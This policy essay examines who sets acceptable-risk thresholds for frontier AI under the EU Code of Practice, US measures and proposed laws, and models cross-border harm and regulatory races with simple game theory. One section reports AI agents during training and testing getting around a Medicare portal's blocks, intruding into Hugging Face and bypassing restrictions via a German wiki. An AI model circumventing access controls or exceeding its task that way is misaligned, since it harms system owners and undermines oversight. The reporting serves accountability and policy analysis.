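The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms that such models in particular could cause. The Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards are ready, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

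The drafting began on 30 July 2024, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, called for participants. According to the Commission, nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, including AI developers, businesses that build on AI models, academics and civil society organisations. They divided the work among four groups. The Commission limited the meeting to "eligible stakeholders" who had signed up by 25 August, so people had less than four weeks in the middle of summer to hear about it and apply.

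The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Their first draft, published in November, drew on a consultation that received nearly 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. Model developers also had their own workshop. After the third draft, participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment in writing, and the Commission offered further workshops to developers and to member states' representatives. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version on 10 July and credited it to 13 experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

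That is wide participation for a technical document, but most participants had a professional interest in AI, and nobody chose them to resemble the European public. Industry groups largely thought the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought its drafters too deferential to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Criticism from both sides would mean the drafters got the balance about right only if public opinion lay halfway between the two groups, and the process had no means of finding out whether it did.

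### Measure 4.1 and who picks the level

Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the rule on acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the code must normally define a series of measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company then describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that method.

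The company must also leave a safety margin, partly in case someone gets around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and where necessary withhold or recall the model.

The company therefore chooses the level. The code contains no maximum probability and no number of deaths, and it lets companies estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer could follow every step without stating what probability of disaster it would accept.

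Requiring tiers to be measurable doesn't make them strict. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' 2025 frameworks with Measure 4.1, including xAI's threshold for losing control of a model, which was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. Anyone can check a figure like that, but xAI chose it, and the Institute found that xAI had not tied it to any specific danger. The AI Office could reasonably object that such a number lacks a justification, but it would have a harder time objecting to a lax number with a well-written justification.

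The code gives the public a very small role. A company must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed. As under the Seoul commitments, it can comply by writing that they don't. Surveys and interviews with ordinary people come last in a list of example methods for gathering information, after web searches and literature reviews. Their purpose is to learn how models affect people, which helps estimate a harm but doesn't show how much of it people would accept.

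### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. According to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in August 2027 for models already on the market. Under the AI Act, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

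These powers enforce the Act, not the code, so a company may reject the code and comply another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance either. Still, the code makes the Commission's job much easier, because signatories must give it their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Before releasing a model, they must also explain why they consider its risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail, and provide at least five random samples from each relevant test.

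With this material, the AI Office can catch a company that has no criteria, ignores its own, or justifies them badly. Its options are less clear if a company openly accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and keeps to that limit, because neither the Act nor the code sets a stricter one. The Commission could still judge the risk too serious and order the company to reduce it. Officials would then be deciding what risk is acceptable for Europe without asking Europeans what they would accept.

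They would also need enough people to make it well. In their July 2025 statement, the code's chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and regular reviews of the code, for instance every two years. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no regulations to enforce but had attracted leading researchers by paying far more than governments usually do. The chairs wrote the code assuming it would apply to between 5 and 15 developers. If the compute figure brings in many more, the same staff will have less time to question each company's reasoning.

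### What American law leaves to companies

American lawmakers have mostly asked companies to disclose their safety practices, and the federal government has relied on voluntary promises. The proposals now before Congress and in the press would go further, but only a proposed ban would define in advance what is unacceptable.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it fix a level of risk? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Yes | No, the company describes its own |
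| White House Accord | No | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Not law | No, a public authority would judge each model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | It bans a capability outright |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. SB 53 sets only part of a threshold. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and it requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model could contribute to one. On the F-N curve used for industrial accidents, this would fix the number of victims (N) but let the company decide what yearly frequency (F) is acceptable.

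SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer that breaks its own published framework. The fines make companies less likely to abandon their commitments, but also give them a reason to commit to less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Anthropic may have an innocent reason for this, since a legal filing needs precise wording and an internal policy needs room to change. But anyone judging the company's risk tolerance would have to know which document it follows when they differ.

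The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI, and called it "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains that the companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They use "will" only when agreeing to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The article's author used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the Accord falls well short of that standard. It also leaves the companies to write the standards they would be audited against.

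### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote an early outline of a law for frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out its five principles in detail:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
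- A government body or approved third party would test and audit models. If one posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with almost the same access as employees.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
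- Models that reached certain capabilities would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop training or deployment if they didn't.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

Unlike the state laws and the Accord, the proposal would move the final decision from the company to a public authority. It doesn't set a level of risk, so the authority would decide what counts as "unacceptable". The fifth principle also can't work until somebody chooses the capabilities and the standards. The five principles don't include a step for consulting the public, but a law could add one by requiring the authority to consult the public on a numerical limit before it blocks or approves its first model.

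Critics doubt both the plan and the company behind it. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to specify them to keep a reluctant company from gaming them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. If Bullock is right, Anthropic lobbied for nearly the opposite of what its chief executive now recommends.

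Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a simpler rule. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains the ban and the pause that Sanders called for at the Pro-Human Assembly, and the ban covers any AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Because this is a red line, Congress would have to agree on when an AI system has surpassed people, rather than on a probability. That point is hard to define for a system that can prove theorems but fails at simple errands.

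The new Congress that meets in January has more reason to act than the last one. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Getting past a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, which Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections, to have a better chance.

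### Have developers taken over a public decision?

Most of these measures let the developer decide the acceptable level of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West consider this a usurpation. They build on Starr's view that technologists should only quantify risk, and that letting them also decide how much is acceptable is a mark of an autocratic society. They add that American safety limits historically came from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Governments have not agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, and developers have substituted their own.

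They also think the arms-race argument changes whose welfare counts. Starr believed that autocracies and armed forces give most weight to preserving the regime, while democracies also weigh the harm to each individual. If a company justifies a risk by the need to beat China, it is asking individuals to bear that risk for the nation's sake. A democracy may ask that of its citizens, but it usually does so through elected officials.

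All this makes a good case that the wrong people are choosing the thresholds, but it doesn't quite show that they took the choice from anyone. A company that published a threshold in 2023, when no law required one, was filling a gap, and the public would hardly have been better off without it. Accusing developers of a takeover requires evidence that they resisted when others tried to decide. Bullock's account of Anthropic's lobbying is such evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) provides more. It reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposal and found that OpenAI had specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than how thresholds would be defined or who would assess them.

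The usual reply is that officials don't know enough to choose. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that key AI risks are poorly understood, that premature rules could be badly designed and hold back progress, and that research alone could take decades to resolve the uncertainty. He would let companies publish rough commitments early and improve them as problems appear. That was a sensible way to begin in 2024, but a model has since reached the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its developer's framework, and the public now relies on those rough commitments for protection.

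The reply also confuses estimating a risk with deciding how much of it to accept, and only the estimate depends on what developers know. The companies also created part of the information gap themselves. thezvi reports that the evaluators now working inside AI companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A legislature can order companies to share what they know, as the EU has begun to do.

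Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a harder objection, which Common Dreams also reports. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one could give companies official permission to continue dangerous work. If so, giving regulators full access would not be enough. This uncertainty is a reason to set a wide safety margin and to require developers to hold back any model they can't show meets the limit. Companies that approve their own models face the same uncertainty, so it doesn't justify leaving the decision to them.

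### Testing whether the public's view counted

An authority that consults people can easily claim to have listened. Anyone can check that claim by looking for a published question, a reasoned response, a visible change and a date for revision.

A consultation has to take place before the decision is made, and it has to ask the public what level of risk is acceptable. The EU's drafting process shows how a consultation with many participants can fail to do this. Participants could suggest better wording for a rule that lets companies choose the level, but the final text set no figure, so a participant who thought a 1 in 10,000 risk was too dangerous had no number to object to.

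A reasoned response addresses the arguments, including those the authority rejected. Suppose the panels chose a risk limit of 1 in 1,000,000 and the authority adopts 1 in 100,000. The authority should explain why it accepted ten times the risk, for instance because the stricter limit would have delayed a group of medicines by two years. Writing "We considered all views carefully" does not explain the choice, because the same sentence could accompany any decision.

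Checking whether the limit changed is less straightforward, because the public may have agreed with the existing one. The regulator could write down its preferred limit before the panels meet, leave it with the oversight committee, and publish it afterwards. Everyone could then compare the regulator's preference, the panels' answer and the final rule, without the regulator's preference having influenced the panels.

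The revision date matters because the first limit will be based on poor estimates. The EU code requires companies to review their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and to record how and why they changed them. A public limit needs the same record, and regulators should consult as much before loosening it as they did before setting it. Otherwise a regulator could adopt the panels' figure and quietly relax it a year later.

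Public input cannot influence a decision that has already been made, however well the authority handles it. Several of the code's example methods for involving people, such as collecting users' feedback and holding "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders", are for monitoring models already on the market. These methods can reveal that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and the developer can then correct it. But they come too late to help decide whether to release a model whose first serious failure might kill thousands of people, or one that anybody can download and keep.

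Consultation on wording is harder to spot because it can appear to pass every test. A regulator might privately settle on a risk of 1 in 10,000, then ask the public whether to call it "acceptable" or "tolerable". If five thousand people reply and most prefer "tolerable", the regulator can change the word, publish its reasons and promise a review in two years without changing which models can go on sale. A better check is to ask the regulator which models it would have blocked if the public had answered differently.

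## How harm from AI crosses borders

A country's rules mostly reach companies that build or sell models there, but those models may harm people anywhere. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes cross-border harms ranging from disasters that no country could handle alone to small private injuries. An Australian mayor, for example, considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, though the claim never went ahead.

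Harm can travel from country A, where a company develops a model, to a person in country C through at least five channels.

| Channel | How harm reaches someone abroad | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system | An AI system gets into foreign computers without anyone telling it to | Documented, with minor harm |
| Misuse by third parties | Criminals or hostile states use a model against people abroad | Documented, but of unknown size |
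| Release of model weights | People keep using copies that the developer can't recall | Copying is documented; serious harm is inferred |
| Dependence on a service | Foreign users lose a service they rely on | Inferred from failures of other software |
| Competitive pressure | A foreign company or government cuts safeguards to keep up | Documented in company policy; a forecast for governments |

Catastrophe through any of these channels is still a forecast. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that every step from a first failure to a disaster needs its own evidence. An AI system opening the wrong files on a foreign server would be evidence that such systems can get into foreign computers, but not that they could shut down a power grid.

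### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government server without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. This agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent found a way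 around the blocks. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server.

The direct harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and described the model's contact with three other government sites as normal. The tabled documents make his reassurance look premature, because one of those sites belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare.

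The slow notification was a bigger problem.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
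| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. It seems not to have known about the breach for most of the first 54, and found it when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It then waited at least another 29 days before writing to an address where members of the public report security flaws. In New York, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable (*Press conference*, 2026).

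A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, but he conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

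OpenAI confirmed at the hearing that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company now monitors models in real time during training tests, which let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

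Nearly all of this information came from the companies. In July, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that people were relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening. The Medicare case supports him, since the Australian government learned of the breach only when OpenAI chose to report it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting. A reporting duty could have removed most of the 29-day wait, but not the earlier 54 days, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach, so Australia would also need a rule on monitoring. It now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Whether the United States owes Australia anything for the breach is a separate question of international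 law.

### Hugging Face and the German wiki

The Hugging Face intrusion is better known but is a weaker example of cross-border harm, because the main victim, Hugging Face, is an American company, as is the developer, OpenAI. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards when the models reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

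AI researchers in many countries use Hugging Face, so serious damage to it could have spread abroad. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the incident for businesses and government on 24 July. The notice is evidence of possible exposure abroad, but not of actual harm.

FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that agents have also got into websites of the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so foreigners are not the only victims. But American officials can regulate OpenAI, while Australian officials have to rely on the company's cooperation or its wish to do business in Australia.

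How soon the public learned of an incident has also depended on how OpenAI classified it. OpenAI says it treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, investigated immediately and disclosed it the next day. When agents used a German wiki to get around restrictions, OpenAI classified this as misalignment instead, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company discussed the wiki case publicly only after Reuters had reported it, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI promised a new reporting framework, but some safety researchers were unconvinced by a voluntary one (Fortune, 2026).

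A website owner in Germany or Australia has little reason to care which label applies. A reporting rule would work better if it depended on whether the AI system had accessed something without permission.

### Harm before release

A threshold that a company applies only at release would not have prevented the Medicare breach or the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the Australian incidents occurred during "internal training and evaluation". Even the review that OpenAI introduced in November, which takes place before employees start using a research model, could come too late, because an agent can do damage during training.

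Such failures can be extremely rare and still affect many people. OpenAI's review of past activity covered "billions" of runs. If one run in 100 million got into a foreign system, a billion runs would produce about ten intrusions before any customer had used the model. Searching for incidents afterwards is also expensive. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data.

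Testers sometimes need to turn safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave OpenAI's models internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do in conditions close to a real attacker's. OpenAI lists this among the tests in which its models accessed the public internet. In a separate test by Irregular, a security company, the models were supposed to have no internet connection but had one by mistake. The imaginary target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site (Willison 2026, *5th August 2026*). A single test can therefore involve a developer in one country, a tester in another and a victim in a third.

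Banning these tests would be a mistake, because capability thresholds depend on them and people everywhere can benefit from the results. A better rule would set a separate threshold for starting a test or training run. The developer or tester might have to show that the model can't reach outside computers or, if it needs internet access, that someone is monitoring it and can stop it immediately. These requirements should be stricter for more capable models and for tests with fewer safeguards.

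Before release, one company usually controls every copy of the model and can stop them all if it notices a problem. After release, the developer also has to worry about what millions of users want to do with the model. Safeguards against a hostile user may not stop an agent that acts harmfully on its own, so a developer that meets the threshold for one of these risks should still have to meet the threshold for the other.

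### Misuse and copies

A model can work as its developer intended and still help someone do harm. Australia's cyber agency warned that state-backed hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the attacks used AI or which company's models the attackers used.

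Knowing which model the hackers used would help show whose threshold could have stopped them. If they had accounts with an American AI company, that company could close the accounts or check identities more carefully. If they used a model built in their own country, an American threshold would have had no direct effect.

A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) can't cut off a user by closing an account, because anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States, such as some versions of Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the model's original developer can't switch it off.

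Suppose people have downloaded a model 10,000 times when its developer discovers that it can help make a dangerous pathogen. The developer publishes a safer version, and people replace 95% of the copies, leaving 500 of the old model. Those who want the dangerous ability are the least likely to switch, so the remaining copies could carry most of the risk. A recall would therefore fail, but this example doesn't show how likely anyone is to use those copies to cause serious harm.

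### Dependence and competition

Losing a foreign service can be harmful too. Suppose 30 hospitals in country C use AI to read scans, and each hospital's service fails on one day in 1,000. If they all use the same service from country A, they will all lose it on the same day about once every three years, whereas separate services that fail independently would almost never all fail on the same day. Other software has already caused this kind of shared failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world and disrupted flights and hospitals.

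A safety threshold can also cause this kind of harm. If A's regulator orders a company to withdraw a model, hospitals in C may lose it the same day. When the danger isn't immediate, the regulator could give the hospitals time to switch to another service, but it would have to know that they depend on the model. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower form of dependence, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer realistically take back control. They present this as a possibility to examine, not a prediction.

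Competitive pressure is the least direct channel, because the harmful model can come from a country other than the one with loose rules. Suppose country A's loose rules let its companies release models quickly. A company in country B cuts its testing from six months to three to keep up, and its model then harms someone in country C. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards to match a competitor is evidence of this pressure, but not of harm abroad.

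Governments may also loosen their limits if others do, though competition doesn't always have this effect. Australian Prime Minister Albanese has tried to attract AI investment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), and Australian security agencies want companies to train models locally so that the government gains "access and influence". But the Medicare breach led Australia to plan stricter rules.

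### Benefits and the limits of blocking

People abroad can also benefit from a model they don't control. A company in A might use the model to find a better medicine, or a programmer might use it to fix a flaw in software that people use everywhere. If a model helps criminals carry out 100 attacks a year in C but also helps programmers prevent 300 others there, C suffers 200 fewer attacks a year overall. A limit that ignored benefits abroad could be too strict, just as one that ignored harm there could be too lax. The benefits are harder to count than the harm because people don't report attacks that never happened.

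If C's government thinks the service's harms outweigh its benefits, it could block the service. That would reduce harm to residents who use it, such as patients who follow a chatbot's bad advice, though some would get around the block by connecting through another country. The block would also deprive everyone else of the benefits, and hospitals that depend on the service would lose it immediately.

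Blocking would do much less about the other channels. A ban on ChatGPT wouldn't have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent was an internal model and the breach didn't require anyone in Australia to use it. A ban in C also wouldn't stop a criminal in B from using the service to attack C's hospitals, or remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded. C could try to block traffic from AI agents instead, but agents can be hard to tell from ordinary visitors, and a public statistics site has to stay open to be useful.

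Better defences at home would help against both rogue agents and criminals. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible but leaves potential victims paying to protect themselves from a risk his company helped create. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised some funding for Australian cyber defences.

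A country may achieve more by threatening to block a service than by blocking it. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, wants companies to be allowed to operate in Australia only if they follow its rules and report regularly on their tests. Unlike a block, such a condition could cover what a company does in its laboratories abroad. It would work best for a country whose market the company wants, and would give little protection to a poor country with few paying customers.

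## Why separate national thresholds are too lax

A country that can't keep out harm from foreign AI depends on how strict foreign governments choose to be. Those governments bear the full burden of their own safety rules, but people abroad get part of the protection. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality. It can make every national threshold too lax, even if every government is honest, well informed and careful to consult its citizens.

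### Five countries choosing alone

Suppose five countries develop AI, and each chooses how strict to be, from s = 0 (no safety rules) to s = 1 (rules that prevent all harm from its AI). The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars a year. Strictness costs a country 5s<sup>2</sup>, so the early precautions are cheap and the last ones are expensive. Moving from 0 to 0.2 costs 0.2, but moving from 0.8 to 1 costs 1.8. Each country's AI causes total harm of 10(1 − s), which falls equally on all five. A country therefore bears

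5s<sup>2</sup> + 2(1 − s) + the harm from the other four

A government acting alone tightens its rules until the extra cost equals the extra benefit to its own country. Raising s increases the cost at a rate of 10s and reduces the harm at home at a rate of 2. These are equal at s = 0.2, which is the level the government chooses. It ignores the harm from the other four countries because it can't change that harm. If all five governments do this, each country bears 0.2 in costs from its rules and 8 in harm, for a total of 8.2.

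If the five countries chose together, they would count the full harm of 10 instead of 2. Then 10s = 10, so s = 1, and each country would pay 5 and suffer no harm.

| Situation | Cost of own rules | Harm suffered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five act alone, at 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| All five are fully strict | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Four are strict and one stays at 0.2: the lax country | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
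| Four are strict and one stays at 0.2: each strict country | 5.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| One is strict and four stay at 0.2: the strict country | 5.0 | 6.4 | 11.4 |

Each of the five countries bears 5 if all are strict and 8.2 if all are lax, so all would gain from being strict together. But a country that defects while the other four comply bears only 1.8, reducing its own burden by 3.2 and adding 6.4 to the others' combined burden. A country that is fully strict on its own bears 11.4, the worst result in the table. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by being lax whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all been strict.

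The answer of 0.2 equals the share of the harm that falls at home. If half of the harm from a country's AI fell at home, the country would choose 0.5 by itself, and if all of it did, it would choose 1. National thresholds can therefore work well for a chatbot that gives bad advice about local tax law, but not for a model that criminals can use anywhere. Consulting the public doesn't solve this problem, because a citizens' panel that weighed only its own country's losses would also choose 0.2.

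### When the harm is five times larger

Some people expect that a large enough danger will make governments careful without any agreement, and the model partly supports this. If each country's AI causes total harm of 50(1 − s), the country's own share is 10(1 − s). Acting alone, it raises s until 10s = 10, so it chooses full strictness (s = 1) out of self-interest, even if the other four countries have no rules.

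| Total harm from each country's AI without rules | Strictness chosen alone | Burden on each country if all act alone | Burden if all are fully strict | Gain from acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 13.75 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 11.2 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Self-interest leads each country to choose full strictness only in the last row. In the rows above it, a greater danger makes each country stricter, but not by enough. Countries gain most from acting together when the danger is serious but each one's own share is still too small to justify full strictness. The more countries share the harm, the greater the danger must be before self-interest is enough. With 20 equal countries instead of five, each would bear a twentieth of the harm, and the total would have to reach 200 before each chose full strictness alone.

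Self-interest also leads governments to set strict thresholds only if they believe in the danger. Suppose the true figure is 50, but one government thinks it is 10. Assuming the others are strict, it chooses 0.2 and expects to bear 1.8. In fact its AI causes harm of 40, or 8 for every country, so four-fifths of the harm falls on the other four countries. In total, the mistaken government bears 8.2, and each of the four careful ones bears 13.

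The table also assumes that each country can always remove its own part of the harm. But some catastrophes would harm every country even if only one let them happen. If each country's harm were 10(1 − the lowest s of the five), being stricter than the laxest country would not reduce it. All five could stay at 0.2 and bear 8.2 each, or all could be fully strict and bear 5 each. In either case, no country would want to move alone, so each would have a reason to match the others but not to become stricter first.

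### How the laxest country dominates

Real risks are likely to fall somewhere between these two cases, with every country adding something and the laxest adding most. Suppose four countries each keep the yearly risk that their AI causes a global catastrophe to 1 in 100,000, and a fifth allows 1 in 1,000. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>4</sup> × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00104

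The total risk is about 1.04 in 1,000, and about 96% of it comes from the fifth country. People in the strict countries may have chosen a limit of 1 in 100,000 after months of deliberation, but they live with a risk about 104 times as high.

The four can do very little about this with their own rules. Even if they eliminated the risk from their own AI, the total would fall only to 1 in 1,000. If the fifth country adopted the same limit as the others, the total would fall by 95%, to 1 in 20,000. Even if the fifth only halved its risk, the total would fall by more than 12 times as much as if the other four reduced theirs to zero. An agreement among the countries that are already careful therefore achieves much less than persuading the careless one to go even part of the way.

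A country has this much influence only if developers there can build dangerous AI. A country with no rules and no frontier developers adds almost nothing to the total unless a developer moves there to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

### What happens when rivals race

The five-country model leaves out competition. Strict rules can slow a country down, and a rival that reaches a powerful technology first may take most of the gains. Researchers have studied this in models of AI races since at least 2016, mostly with two rivals, which can be companies or countries.

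Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) discuss the problem between companies informally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argue that cooperation is more likely when rivals trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates. By this standard, the five countries are badly placed to cooperate. A country loses 3.2 by cooperating alone and gains 3.2 by cheating on the others, which is as much as it gets from full cooperation. Askell and colleagues also point out that companies have less reason to cut corners if being first isn't worth much, and that being first may not be worth much in AI.

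*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal model of developers racing towards a prize. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the prize is close and far larger than anything the developers earn along the way, the outcome depends on two comparisons.

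If two safe developers race each other, they share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, v times sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for the pair when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v

An unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize, however. If rivals are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being unsafe wins three times as much of the prize as being safe, before counting speed and setbacks. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only when 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

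p > 1 − 1/(3v)

For developers that gain 50% more speed by ignoring safety, the two limits are a 33% and a 78% risk of a setback. Above 78%, the risk is enough to make developers choose safety without any rules. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off developing safely but race unsafely anyway, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for the group, so regulation does harm.

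The group in that last result consists only of the developers. Han and colleagues show that the limits don't change when a setback also hurts the other racers, but their analysis still leaves out harm to people outside the race. A 30% chance of disaster can look worthwhile to two companies that would lose only a prize. The hospital patients in country C, who would gain nothing from the race, would set a far lower limit.

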